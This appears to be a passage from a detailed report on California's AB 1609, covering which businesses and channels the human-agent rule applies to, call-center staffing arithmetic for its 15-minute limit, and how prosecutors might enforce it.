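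It is less clear how the Act treats channels that a company opens after January 1. Suppose a retailer launches customer service on WhatsApp in March 2027, with a chatbot and no agents. The retailer could argue that the Act doesn't require human service there because the channel wasn't available by January 1. The better reading is that the exclusion protects companies from having to open new channels. Once a company opens one, the duty to provide a way to ask for an agent "on all platforms" should apply.

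Four groups are outside the Act entirely, some of them only in part.

Three types of licensed hospital are exempt when they communicate about health care services, which includes almost anything a patient might call about. The exemption doesn't cover health insurers, independent medical practices or laboratories, so a large insurer has to comply with both the Act and the ten-minute rule for health plans. The Act's limit is longer, but the insurer still has to meet the ten-minute one because section 22629 leaves duties under other laws in place.

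The exemption for consumer reporting agencies is broader because it covers the whole agency, not just certain communications. Someone who finds another person's debt on their credit report has no right under the Act to talk to a human at the credit bureau that produced it, and neither does someone who pays the bureau for monthly monitoring.

Business-only lines are exempt if they aren't intended for general customer use and are reserved for the company's employees or for dealings with other organizations. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for companies that sell software to other businesses, still opposed the bill on August 25, five days after the final amendments. It objected that the bill covered business-to-business services, though it recognized that they weren't the intended focus. A corporate client has no rights under the Act regardless, because it isn't a "natural person".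 But if a software company uses one phone number for both corporate clients and individuals who bought a single license, the line isn't "solely" for business and the individuals can invoke the Act's 15-minute requirement.

The fourth exemption covers telecommunications and water services subject to the Public Utilities Commission's General Order 133 or General Order 103-A, but only while the company complies with the order and any corrective action plan. If a landline company misses its standard for answering calls, its customers may gain rights under AB 1609. But the commission measures that standard by the month, so on March 3 nobody can know whether the company will have complied for March, or whether the Act applies to a call made that day.

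The exemption also applies to particular services rather than to the whole company. General Order 133 deals with phone service, not home internet access, and doesn't yet cover mobile phones. A customer who buys a landline, a mobile plan and broadband from the same company might have to accept the commission's standard for a question about the landline but could use the Act for the other two. It's unclear which would apply to a question about the combined bill.

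### Electricity companies, banks, airlines and free apps

The Act does not exempt private electricity companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis says the exemptions are for businesses that are "otherwise regulated", which also describes these companies, but the Act lists only the telecommunications and water orders. A customer with a question about an electricity bill can therefore ask for a person. During an emergency power shutoff, the company is excused if the shutoff prevents it from complying. A city-owned utility, like the one in Los Angeles, is presumably not a "private business", so the Act would not apply to it.

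The Act also covers banks, but not necessarily for every product. It counts something as a service only if the customer has paid or will pay money for it. A loan with interest and an account with a monthly fee clearly qualify. A free checking account may not, especially if the bank also offers a premium version. The customer's rights could then depend on whether they had ever paid a fee on the account. A bank that relied on this would have to separate callers who had paid a fee from those who had not, and it would still have to provide an agent when a customer with a free account had questions about a mortgage.

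AB 1609 doesn't exempt airlines by name either. Their customers may have trouble with the account address, because many passengers book as guests or through a travel website and have no account with the airline. Airlines could also challenge AB 1609 under the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. An airline might argue that answering customers is one of those services. AB 1609 doesn't address this conflict, so a court may have to resolve it.

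The Act mostly does not cover free apps. A social network funded by advertising provides no "services" under the Act, because its users pay nothing. Its help chatbot might not even have to identify itself, since the definition of a customer service chatbot refers to the sale or delivery of goods or services.

It is less clear how the Act treats apps with both a free and a paid plan. The Act excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" to people who could pay later. This exclusion plainly applies to someone who uses the free plan of a music app. If it applies to the whole app, it also excludes the subscriber who pays $12 a month, and any company could escape the Act by adding a free plan. The words "parts of services" allow a narrower reading, in which only the free plan is excluded. That reading better fits the rest of the definition, which expressly includes subscriptions.

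### A request at 12:05 on a Friday

Suppose a furniture retailer with $2 billion in revenue has agents on duty from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. California time, Monday to Friday. A customer in Fresno whose sofa arrived with a cracked leg types "I want to talk to a person" into the retailer's chatbot at 12:05 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027.

The retailer has until 12:20 to connect an agent. The chatbot first asks for the order number and a photograph, which takes until 12:10 but doesn't move the deadline. If an agent joins the chat at 12:17, the retailer has met the deadline. If nobody joins until 12:31 and the retailer never offers an appointment, it has missed the deadline, and whether it has broken the law depends on whether it acted in good faith.

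The retailer could instead offer an appointment. At 12:12, the chatbot proposes a call on Monday at 11:40 a.m., which is within one business day however the day is counted. A call at 4:30 p.m. that Monday might be too late. It would miss the deadline if the business day runs from the time of the request, and so ends at 12:05 p.m. on Monday, but would meet it if the retailer has all of the next business day. If the customer made the same request a week later, the following Monday would be Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday, so the retailer could schedule the call for Tuesday, January 19, almost four days after the request.

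Suppose the agent did join at 12:17. At 12:25, the agent asks the customer to wait while they check with the warehouse. This wait may last until 12:40. The agent returns at 12:39, talks for two minutes and leaves to check something else, then keeps repeating this pattern of 14 minutes of waiting and two minutes of conversation. No single wait is too long, but by 1:27 the customer has waited 56 minutes over four waits since the agent joined. A fifth wait, starting at 1:29, reaches the one-hour limit at 1:33. If the 12 minutes before the agent joined also counted, the customer would have reached the limit at 1:19.

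The customer may still have a broken sofa at 1:33. If the agent returns and refuses to replace it, the retailer has still met the Act's time limits. The customer's claim then depends on the warranty and other consumer law.

A customer who first asks at 5:55 p.m. on Friday has asked during regular business hours, even though the 15 minutes would end after the agents go home. The retailer can connect the customer before closing, keep an agent late or book a call for Monday.

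At 7:30 p.m., the retailer doesn't have to provide a way to ask for an agent. The chatbot can explain that agents return on Monday at 8 a.m., and the customer can ask again then, which restarts the 15-minute period. If the retailer leaves the request feature on overnight and the customer uses it, the safest course is to offer an appointment for Monday, because the time limits apply to requests made through the feature and don't expressly exclude those made after closing. Even after closing, the chatbot can't tell a customer who asks that "Anna" is a real person.

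## How companies are preparing and what a 15-minute limit demands of a call center

After the governor signed the act, companies had just over three months to prepare for January 1. Most public information about their preparations comes from customer service software suppliers. On October 28, PYMNTS reported that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys were building the handoff into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charged for conversations that a human finishes.

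### What suppliers and companies have changed

Zendesk's free handoffs predate the bill. In August 2024, the company announced that clients would pay only for problems its chatbots resolved on their own (Zendesk, 2024). Computer Weekly reported that this excluded any query the chatbot had to pass to a person. Some clients had previously been on plans based on how many people used the chatbot each month. In the pricing tiers it introduced on May 18, 2026, Zendesk calls a free handoff an "assisted escalation". The client pays nothing if a human agent finishes the job, even if the chatbot has collected information, confirmed the customer's identity or helped choose a queue.

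A Zendesk client owes no chatbot fee when it passes a customer to a human agent, though it still pays for the agent's time. Zendesk therefore has a reason to sell chatbots that hand over as rarely as possible. As one safeguard, it waits until a customer has been quiet for 72 hours before deciding whether to bill for the conversation. A language model then checks the text for signs that the customer got what they asked for.

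On November 12, Zendesk announced plans with unlimited "seats", the accounts that human agents need to use the software. This newer change may help more with the Act. Suppliers have traditionally charged for each seat, which makes it expensive to give accounts to back-office staff who answer customers for only a few busy hours a month. With unlimited seats, a company can call on those staff whenever the queue grows. Zendesk presents the plans as a way to pay for results and advertises automating up to 84 percent of requests. It also cites a survey in which 84 percent of consumers said human help should always be available.

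Salesforce was also developing customer service tools before the Act was signed. In June, Dotson (2026) reported on its new customer service product in *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*, and the company already sold tools that pass a customer's history to an agent. The Act probably did more to help these suppliers sell existing products than to prompt new ones.

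Best Buy, a retailer large enough for the Act to cover, has tried to use AI to resolve customers' problems on the first call. PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around* (2026), published four days before the signing, describes a customer who has to explain a laptop fault to one department and then again to another. Best Buy gave its AI the company's policies, troubleshooting guides and repair data. That should reduce transfers, but it doesn't show how long a customer who asks for a person will wait.

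In 2025, HP made callers wait at least 15 minutes, hoping that they would look for help online, according to *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses* (Mitchell, 2026). Its agents complained about the angry customers who eventually got through, and HP dropped the policy. A company that did this in California after January 1 would have trouble showing that it had made a good faith effort to connect callers to a person within 15 minutes.

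### How many agents it takes

Software can route a request, but an agent has to be free to take it. Call centers commonly estimate how many agents they need with Erlang C, a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917. It uses the number of requests per hour, the average time an agent spends on each one and the number of agents on duty.

Suppose 100 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes, including any notes the agent writes afterward. That makes 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep ten agents constantly busy. With exactly ten agents, the queue would tend to keep growing, because requests arrive unevenly. Agents who sit idle in a quiet moment can't use those minutes later, when eight customers arrive at once.

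To find out how much eleven or twelve agents would help, let *a* be the workload (here 10), *n* the number of agents, *h* the average handling time and *t* the waiting limit. Two intermediate quantities are:

X = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

The share of customers who have to wait at all is C = X / (S + X). The share who wait longer than *t* is:

C × e^(−(n − a) × t / h)

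Here *e* is about 2.718, and *t* and *h* must be in the same unit. With 12 agents, C is 0.449, so about 45 percent of customers wait. For a limit of 15 minutes, the exponent is −(12 − 10) × 15 / 6, or −5, and e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067. Multiplying C by e⁻⁵ gives about 0.003, so about 0.3 percent of customers wait longer than 15 minutes.

| Agents on duty | Share of time agents are busy | Customers who wait at all | Over 1 minute | Over 5 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
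|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 58% | 30% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 32% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 17% | 2.3% | 0.02% |

Adding a twelfth agent reduces the number of customers who wait more than 15 minutes from five or six an hour to about one every three hours. Keeping late connections below 1 percent takes 12 agents with the 15-minute limit and would have taken 14 with the five-minute limit in the March version of the bill.

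On an ordinary day, the Act's limit is also easier to meet than the older standards for regulated companies. Answering 80 percent of these calls within 60 seconds, the standard for California phone companies, would take 13 agents. Meeting Spain's target of 95 percent within three minutes would take 14. A company that already keeps its average wait to a minute or two probably needs few or no extra agents for steady demand.

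Large call centers also need fewer agents relative to demand. With 1,000 requests an hour instead of 100, the work would keep 100 agents constantly busy, and 102 agents are enough to limit late connections to about 0.5 percent. That is fewer than the 120 agents that multiplying the earlier twelve by ten would suggest, because in a large group somebody is nearly always about to finish a call. The Act covers only businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, so many of them can benefit from this, provided that any agent can take any request.

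### What could throw off the estimate

The formula assumes that customers act independently and that requests arrive at a steady average rate. It assumes that conversation lengths follow a particular statistical pattern, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that every agent can handle any request, takes customers in order, and has one conversation at a time. The twelve agents are all at their desks, so a company needs more than twelve on its payroll to cover breaks, training and illness.

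The formula also wrongly assumes that nobody hangs up. In a survey of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, a company that sells customer service AI, more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away (Tangermann, 2026, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*). People may wait longer once they know a person is coming. Each customer who gives up shortens the queue for everyone behind them, so real waits are often shorter than the formula predicts. A company could have good figures partly because its service drove people away. Some of them will call again later and add to the next hour's demand.

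This may change if customers have AI assistants wait for them. Zendesk's November announcement included a public directory that helps personal AI assistants find a company's official customer service channels. An assistant that can contact a company could presumably also ask for a person and stay in the queue until one answered. Fewer requests would then be abandoned before a person answered.

The number of requests is harder to predict than the waiting time. Mitchell reports Gartner's warning that rules giving customers a right to a human could increase demand for agents by as much as 30 percent over two years. The article was about the January proposal, which had a five-minute limit, and the figure is an upper bound for rules of this kind, not a forecast for California. In the example, a 30 percent increase would mean that 130 customers an hour ask for a person. Twelve agents can serve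 only 120, so the queue would keep growing. Fifteen agents would bring late connections back to about 0.3 percent.

A small change in how customers use a chatbot can produce an increase of that size. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, says that AI already does up to 90 percent of the company's own customer service (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). Suppose a company gets 1,000 contacts an hour, and its chatbot finishes 90 percent of them and leaves 100 for human agents. If a more visible option to ask for a person reduces the chatbot's share to 87 percent, the agents get 130 contacts, which is 30 percent more.

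Longer conversations have the same effect. As chatbots take over the simple questions, disputes and unusual cases make up a larger share of agents' conversations. In the example, twelve agents are fully occupied once the average conversation reaches 7.2 minutes, only 72 seconds longer than before.

### When everyone asks at once

Twelve agents can handle 120 requests an hour. Suppose a subscription company sends out its monthly bills and 180 customers ask for a person between 9 and 10 a.m. Erlang C no longer applies, because requests arrive faster than the agents can handle them, but simple arithmetic gives a good estimate.

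If three customers a minute join the queue and agents serve two, the queue grows by one person a minute. A queue that is empty at 9:00 has 30 people in it at 9:30. The agents need 15 minutes to serve 30 people, so anyone who joins after 9:30 waits longer than the limit. By 10:00 the queue has 60 people and the wait is half an hour.

When demand falls back to 100 an hour, the queue shrinks slowly because the agents can serve only 20 more customers an hour than that. The wait stays above 15 minutes until 11:30, and the queue isn't empty until 1 p.m. A single busy hour makes about 240 customers wait longer than 15 minutes, and most of them asked for an agent after that hour had ended.

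The company could avoid this by having 15 agents on duty during the busy hour. The queue would reach 30 people by 10:00, but 15 agents could serve them in 12 minutes. With a five-minute limit, the company would need 17 agents. These estimates leave out random variation, so a cautious manager would add one agent to each figure. Even so, a 15-minute limit lets a company keep some callers waiting during a short peak instead of adding enough agents to answer them all immediately.

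Companies can also cause a surge themselves. Zendesk says clients can change the default setting so that the chatbot pauses once they have used up the resolutions they paid for. A company that did this to control its software bill would send many more requests to its human agents on the day the allowance ran out, and would have difficulty arguing that the surge was unforeseeable.

### Moving requests out of the peak

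Appointments let the company handle the surge without extra agents. Suppose the queue grows to 30 people by 9:30. For the next half hour, the company gives every third customer an appointment and lets the other two wait. The queue stops growing, and everyone in it reaches an agent within about 15 minutes. By 10:00 the company has 30 appointments to keep, and these appointments spare about 240 people a longer wait. The agents clear the queue by 11:30 and could call the 30 customers in the next hour and a half. In practice, the company would start offering appointments a little before 9:30, to allow for bad luck, and spread the calls over the afternoon.

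The operations researchers Mor Armony and Constantinos Maglaras studied a similar arrangement in two papers published in 2004. In one of their models, a call center tells customers their expected wait and lets them choose a callback within a guaranteed time instead of holding. Agents serve the customers on hold first and turn to the callbacks when the center might otherwise miss the guarantee. For large call centers, this keeps hold times about as short as possible while still meeting the guarantee. They also found that telling customers the current wait works better than quoting a long-run average.

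Customers in that model choose between waiting and a callback, while the Act leaves the choice to the company. The model's callbacks also only have to happen before a deadline, so agents can make them whenever the queue is short, but an appointment under the Act has to be at a specific time. If the company promised to call at 11:40, an agent must be free then, even if six people have just joined the queue and the same agent had nothing to do at 11:20. Appointments are therefore more convenient for customers, who know when to expect the call, but less useful for filling agents' idle time.

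A company could go further and answer nearly every request with an appointment, as the Act allows. When a customer types "agent", the chatbot would offer three appointment times on the next business day and book the one the customer picks, so nobody would wait in a queue.

Appointments would save little labor, because they change when the work happens and not how much of it there is. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests over a ten-hour day, half of them in a three-hour peak. To serve everyone live, it would need about 19 agents during the peak and nine for the rest of the day, or 120 hours of work. With appointments spread evenly over the next day, it could manage with 11 agents throughout, or 110 hours. Ten would be enough if no conversation ran long, but a single long one would delay all of that agent's later appointments. The company would save about 8 percent of the hours and would no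 longer have to find eight to ten people willing to work a three-hour shift.

A company also cannot use appointments to postpone work indefinitely. If 1,000 customers ask each day and the agents can call only 900, the company is 100 calls behind after one day and 500 behind after five. It would soon have no appointments left to offer within one business day. Even a company that relies entirely on appointments therefore needs enough agents to meet its average demand.

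Callbacks also save the company work in a less welcome way, when customers drop out before speaking to anyone. Some will miss the call because they are at work or don't answer unknown numbers, and others will give up before the appointment. If one in ten drops out, the company in this example saves ten hours of work a day, or more if those customers have the problems that take longest to resolve. Zendesk's rules for an older version of its chat window count a conversation as unresolved if the customer requested a callback, so Zendesk doesn't profit from these dropouts. A company that wants customers to get the call can send a reminder, display its name on the caller's screen and try a second time.

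Appointments work best for problems that can wait. A customer disputing last month's bill may prefer a call at 11:40 tomorrow to 14 minutes on hold, but someone at an airport after a cancelled flight needs an agent now. A sensible system would sort callers by urgency and keep the live queue open for those who can't wait, though the Act doesn't require this.

### What a good handoff carries over

The agent who picks up needs to know who the customer is and what has already happened. If the customer with the $90 charge has logged in, the chatbot should let the agent know that it has confirmed the customer's identity, so that the agent doesn't ask for an account number and date of birth again. The agent should still make further checks for a risky request, such as moving money out of a dead relative's account.

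The history should include the date of the cancellation, the date of the charge, what the customer wants and what the chatbot has already said, especially if it promised or refused a refund. A summary is quicker to read than the full conversation, but a language model can leave out something important when it writes one, so the agent should have both.

Good information also reduces the number of agents a company needs. If the average conversation drops from six minutes to five because customers no longer have to repeat themselves, ten agents can meet the 15-minute limit as reliably as twelve could before. *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI* (Veiga, 2026) reported that by October, customer service teams were using AI to preserve this kind of context. But *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* (Knight, 2026) reported in September that AI was widespread in customer service,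 but few companies had connected their systems, data and workflows well enough to resolve problems from start to finish. If the billing and chat systems don't share records, the agent will have to ask about the $90 charge again.

Under the Act, the 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person, so the record should also include that time. Many call centers measure waiting from when a customer joins the queue. If a chatbot first spends six minutes asking questions, this measure omits those minutes. Counting them would raise the share of late connections from 0.3 to 2.2 percent with 12 agents, and from 5.6 to 15 percent with 11. The simplest remedy is to put the customer in the queue immediately and ask the questions while they wait. The record should also keep a running total of later holds as the customer moves between agents, because the one-hour limit covers all of them.

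The system first has to detect that a customer is asking for a person. In the Parloa survey, more than half of respondents admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and 43.9 percent of those did so by yelling "human" or "person", so a phone system should recognize those words. About 17 percent swore, which isn't a clear request for a person, but a chatbot could reasonably respond by asking whether the customer wants one.

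Getting the customer to someone with the right skills is harder, because specialization makes queues longer. If the large call center with 1,000 requests an hour, where 102 agents were enough, splits its agents into ten specialist teams, each with its own queue and 100 requests an hour, each team needs 12 agents to do about as well, or 120 in all. The extra agents are needed because customers may wait for the billing team while agents in the delivery team have nothing to do. A company can avoid some of this by training most agents to handle common problems, including modest refunds, and keeping small teams for the rest.

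It could also use appointments to find the right person. An agent who has read the history and can refund the $90 charge could call the customer the next morning. That would be later than a live connection but might take less of the customer's time.

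## How the law will be enforced from January 1, 2027

No prosecutor can sue under the Act until January 1, 2027, so courts have had no chance to settle its open questions. The attorney general could publish advice for companies but has no power under the Act to write binding rules. For now, the best guides are the signed text in GovBuddy, the committee analyses and how courts have applied similar California laws.

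### Who counts as a public prosecutor

The Act lets "a public prosecutor" sue but doesn't define the term. Other California laws define it in different ways. The definition in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 180* (2025) covers the attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys, county counsels and any other city or county prosecutor, but it applies only to one chapter of the Labor Code. The Government Code section in Counsel Stack's *California § 26500* (2026) makes the district attorney the public prosecutor unless another law provides otherwise, but that section is about prosecuting crimes.

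A court would probably adopt a definition close to the Labor Code's list, because the narrower definition would exclude the attorney general. Legislators clearly expected the attorney general to bring cases, since the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated what that would cost.

It is less clear how far city attorneys in smaller cities can enforce the Act. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, lets the attorney general and any district attorney seek penalties. But city attorneys generally can't do so on their own unless their city has more than 750,000 people, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026). The Act has no population limit, so the city attorney of a smaller city such as Fresno might be able to sue under it without being able to seek UCL penalties alone.

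Local prosecutors matter because the state may not bring cases. The Appropriations staff expected the state Department of Justice to spend nothing if it brought no cases, and they noted a forecast of state deficits of around $35 billion a year from 2027–28. A single county might be able to enforce the law statewide. The law firm Steptoe (2024) cites a 2020 California Supreme Court decision, *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court*, which allows a county prosecutor to seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for conduct outside the county. Courts have not tested whether this also applies to penalties under AB 1609.

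### What counts as one violation

A company can owe up to $5,000 for its "initial" violation and $10,000 for every "subsequent" one, but the Act doesn't define a violation. Suppose that over ten business days, a retailer with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest the Act covers, fails 200 Californians who ask to speak to a person, and has no valid excuse. Its maximum penalty would depend on what the court counts as one violation.

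| How the court counts | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure is one violation | $5,000 | 0.001% |
| Each day is a violation | $95,000 | 0.02% |
| Each request is a violation, but all are "initial" | $1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Each request is a violation, and all but the first are "subsequent" | $1,995,000 | 0.4% |

Under the third method, a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already punished an earlier one. Some companies will surely argue for this reading, but the Act doesn't mention an earlier judgment, and "subsequent" more naturally means "later".

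If the whole failure counts as one violation, a case is hardly worth bringing, because the maximum penalty would pay for only about five hours of court time. Appropriations staff estimated that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run.

In its June letter, the California Chamber of Commerce asked that penalties not apply "on a per customer, per-interaction, or per-call basis". It also wanted a violation to require systemic or repeated failures, or willful disregard of the law, rather than an agent's isolated mistake. The final text includes neither change. That omission helps a prosecutor who wants to count each call as a violation, but the text doesn't expressly allow this, so the question remains open.

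Counting each mishandled request as a separate violation seems the better reading. A company must make the effort for "a customer who requests" an agent, which suggests that it owes the duty to each customer and breaks it separately each time. Zbur's deletion of the "pattern or practice" requirement in April also supports this reading. The best counterargument is that good faith depends on a company's general standards, so one bad staffing policy is one violation however many people it keeps waiting.

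A judge could set each penalty far below the maximum. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the trial court found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law and imposed $1,250 for each, nearly $344 million in total (Justia summary). *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling* (Tushnet, 2024) reports that in a case against the former owners of an online university, the trial court found 1,243,099 violations and imposed $22,375,782, or $18 for each.

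The retailer's 200 failures would cost $250,000 at $1,250 each and $3,600 at $18 each. A judge with only 200 violations to punish might well set a higher amount for each. The UCL lists factors for judges to consider when setting the amount, such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was, but AB 1609 does not.

The Act puts "not exceeding" before the $5,000 but doesn't repeat it before the $10,000, so a prosecutor could argue that the larger amount is fixed. The Chamber, which had good reason to look for this problem, treated both amounts as caps.

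A prosecutor could also sue under the UCL, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" business practice. UCL penalties go up to $2,500 per violation, which would add as much as $500,000 for the 200 requests. The Act mentions only penalties, but the UCL also allows a court to order a company to change its practices. An order to fix the phone line would help future callers more than a fine would. Steptoe adds that public prosecutors can now seek disgorgement, which forces a company to give up its profits from the misconduct.

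Prosecutors also have more time to sue under the UCL, which allows four years. AB 1609 sets no deadline, and California's general limit for penalties owed to the state is one year.

### When a company may miss the 15 minutes

To win a case about the first time limit, a prosecutor would have to show that a Californian asked for a person during business hours and was neither connected within 15 minutes nor given an appointment within one business day. The company could avoid a penalty if it made a good faith effort, which the Act defines as using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are "designed and intended to achieve compliance".

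According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, a company that meets this definition is "insulated from liability". The definition sets no maximum number of late connections.

Companies need some such protection because some customers will wait a long time by chance, even with sensible staffing. In the earlier example of a call center with 12 agents and 100 requests an hour, about 0.3 percent of customers waited more than 15 minutes. Over a year of 250 ten-hour days, that is about 750 people. If all of them were Californians without appointments and each counted as a violation, the company could face up to $7.5 million in penalties.

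The Act doesn't settle who has to prove good faith. Since the duty is to make an effort, the prosecutor may have to show that the company didn't make one. But the definition works much like a defense, and the company has the evidence, so a court might require the company to prove that it meets the definition.

Either way, the case would depend largely on internal documents such as staffing plans, demand forecasts and managers' bonus targets. A written policy of answering within 15 minutes wouldn't be enough if the staffing plan assumed a 40-minute wait, because the company has to *use* its standards. What managers did after seeing reports of late connections would also matter.

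The Chamber wanted the definition to end after "practicable", which it called an objective and familiar test. It said that adding "designed and intended" would make courts examine a company's state of mind without changing what the company has to do.

The first half of this objection is fair. Two companies could have the same software, staff and waiting times, and only one might be found in violation because of an email from a manager who didn't care about the limit. The second half is wrong, because the added words change the duty. Without them, a company could call a 40-minute target commercially reasonable if most retailers took 40 minutes to answer. The added words require it to aim for the Act's limits instead. Intentions also matter only after a company has missed a limit, since a company that connects everybody on time complies whatever its managers think.

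A company that often keeps customers waiting more than 15 minutes is in a weaker position than the definition first suggests. In the example, 5.6 percent of customers waited too long when the company had 11 agents instead of 12. The company could plausibly blame a poor forecast in the first month. But if it saw the same figure every month for a year and changed nothing, its standards would hardly look "designed" to comply.

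The option to offer appointments further weakens a company's excuse for missing the 15-minute limit. A chatbot can offer an appointment in the fourteenth minute at almost no cost, so a company that kept people waiting would have to explain why it didn't offer one. A company that offers appointments and keeps them can miss the 15-minute limit every day without breaking the Act.

Good faith is relevant only to the time limits. It won't excuse a company whose chatbot claims to be human, or one that gives customers no simple way to ask for a person. Prosecutors can check for both violations online, and the first cases may well involve them.

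### Outages and emergencies

The Act separately excuses companies that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control or because of "extraordinary or emergency situations". These situations include computer and telecom outages, and local and statewide emergencies such as grid emergencies and public safety power shutoffs.

The Chamber had asked for outages and shutoffs to be listed as examples of circumstances beyond a company's control. Zbur put them in the second group instead, which doesn't mention control, so the excuse may be broader than the Chamber requested. It could cover a bank whose app fails because the bank installed a faulty update. A prosecutor would answer that only an "extraordinary" outage counts, which would exclude an app that fails every two weeks.

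The Chamber also mentioned cyberattacks and severe weather in its letter. The Act names neither, but its list of examples is open-ended, and a serious attack or storm would probably qualify under one of the two groups.

In every case, the emergency has to be the reason the company couldn't comply. A wildfire near San Diego doesn't excuse delays at a call center in Ohio unless calls prompted by the fire caused them. A rush of calls after monthly bills go out isn't an unforeseen circumstance, because the company chose the billing date.

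A company may still be excused for long waits after the emergency ends. In the earlier example of a surge in requests, waits stayed above 15 minutes for an hour and a half after the busy hour. A company whose app was down from 9 to 10 could reasonably say that the outage was still delaying callers at 11:15, but not the next morning.

"Unforeseen circumstances" still has no definition, although the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in April that Zbur add one.

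### How to prove that a customer waited too long

The Act doesn't require companies to record or report their response times. Prosecutors can demand a company's records, though they may first need a reason to do so. The Reason Foundation therefore overstated the problem when it warned that complaints would be the only evidence.

Call center software commonly stores the time of each call, transfer and hold. The attorney general can subpoena such records before suing, and any prosecutor can demand them during a lawsuit. But the Act doesn't require companies to keep them, so a company that routinely deletes its logs after 60 days might have few left when a prosecutor asks for them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the records it still has.

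The logs may also not show when the customer made the request, since many systems start timing only when the customer joins the queue. An investigator would need the chatbot's transcript or a recording of the call to find that time.

Customers can supply some of the evidence. A saved chat with timestamps shows when the customer typed "agent" and when a person replied, if one did. A phone bill shows how long a call lasted, but not how much of that time the customer spent waiting. Without a recording, the customer has to rely on memory for the rest.

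Courts can require proof of what was said before imposing penalties for spoken statements. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeals court struck out the penalties for oral sales pitches because that proof was missing, which reduced the total to about $302 million.

Complaints can help identify companies that may be breaking the law, but they are a poor measure of how often a company breaks it, because customers who reach a person quickly don't complain to the attorney general. Investigators could measure this better with test calls. If they called a company at 400 randomly chosen times and waited longer than the law allows on 80 of the calls, the true share of late connections would probably be between 16 and 24 percent.

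The time limits protect only customers who have a California account address and need help with goods or services, so an investigator who tests a company with an invented problem might not qualify. Tests by real account holders with real questions would be safer evidence. Either kind of test could justify a demand for the company's own records.

A prosecutor wouldn't have to examine every call to count violations. Tushnet reports that in the online university case, the appeals court approved the trial court's use of sampling. Suppose a company gets 250,000 requests a year from Californians, and a random sample shows that 20 percent led to neither a timely connection nor an appointment. That suggests 50,000 failures, for which the maximum penalty is about $500 million. A judge would certainly impose less, since that could equal the annual revenue of the smallest company the Act covers. At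 $18 per failure, the penalty would be $900,000.

Sampling can't show whether the company acted in good faith. But good faith depends mostly on standards that apply to every call, so a court might be able to decide that question once for all 50,000 calls.

### Whether customers can sue under another law

The Act doesn't give customers a right to sue. Nobody has tested whether they can use it in a lawsuit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

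The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of breaking the federal Truth in Savings Act, which regulates what banks tell people about their accounts. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue for damages, so the customers sued under the UCL instead. The bank argued that Congress had ruled out private enforcement.

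The court sided with the customers. It reasoned that a UCL suit borrows the other law's rules to decide what is "unlawful" but doesn't enforce that law. The lack of a right to sue under the other law therefore doesn't block a UCL suit. To block one, another provision "must actually 'bar' the action" or clearly permit the conduct. Congress had also kept a clause that preserved consistent state laws, including the UCL.

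Lawyers disagree about how far *Rose* goes. UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) reads the decision as confirming that a violation of any law can support a UCL claim, whether or not that law lets individuals sue. The law firm Seyfarth thinks the court accepted the defendants' general rule that a UCL claim fails if lawmakers specifically meant to bar private enforcement, and that the customers won because of an exception. *Rose* has support for both views, since the court agreed that plaintiffs may not use the UCL to "plead around" a decision to bar private suits.

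AB 1609's statement that it "does not establish a private right of action" could bar private suits under other laws based on violations of the act, or it could mean only that the act itself creates no right to sue. The wording fits the second meaning better. When California's legislature wanted to bar such suits in the state's consumer privacy law, it provided that the law's general rules may not serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law. AB 1609 has no such sentence. Section 22629 also makes the act's remedies "cumulative" to those under other laws, similar to the clause that helped the customers in *Rose*.

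Companies can point to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which describes the bill as enforceable "by public prosecutors only". The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff also thought that leaving enforcement to prosecutors would spare companies "superfluous litigation". These statements show what staff expected, but neither is in the law, and customers have the better argument based on its wording alone.

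Private plaintiffs' harder problem is showing a loss. They can sue under the UCL only if they "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition", a statutory rule that Justice Evans quotes in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). They must also show that the unfair practice caused the loss, as Justice Fybel held in *Hall v. Time Inc* (2008). Prosecutors don't have to meet the loss requirement.

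The customer with the wrong $90 charge lost that money before the wait began, so the wait didn't cause the loss. The wait took 40 minutes of their time, which a court may not treat as money or property. A subscriber would have a better case if they called on the last day before a renewal, asked for a person in order to cancel, never reached one and then paid $90 for another year. The failure to connect the call arguably caused that payment.

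Organizations may find it easier to sue. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the Aetna case allows an organization to sue if unfair competition threatens a mission it already had and it spends money to respond, apart from the costs of the lawsuit. Staff time counts, even if the staff are salaried. A consumer group with an advice line could therefore sue if its employees spent hours helping people reach a company's agents. The group's hours on hold would count as lost property, though the customer's own hours might not.

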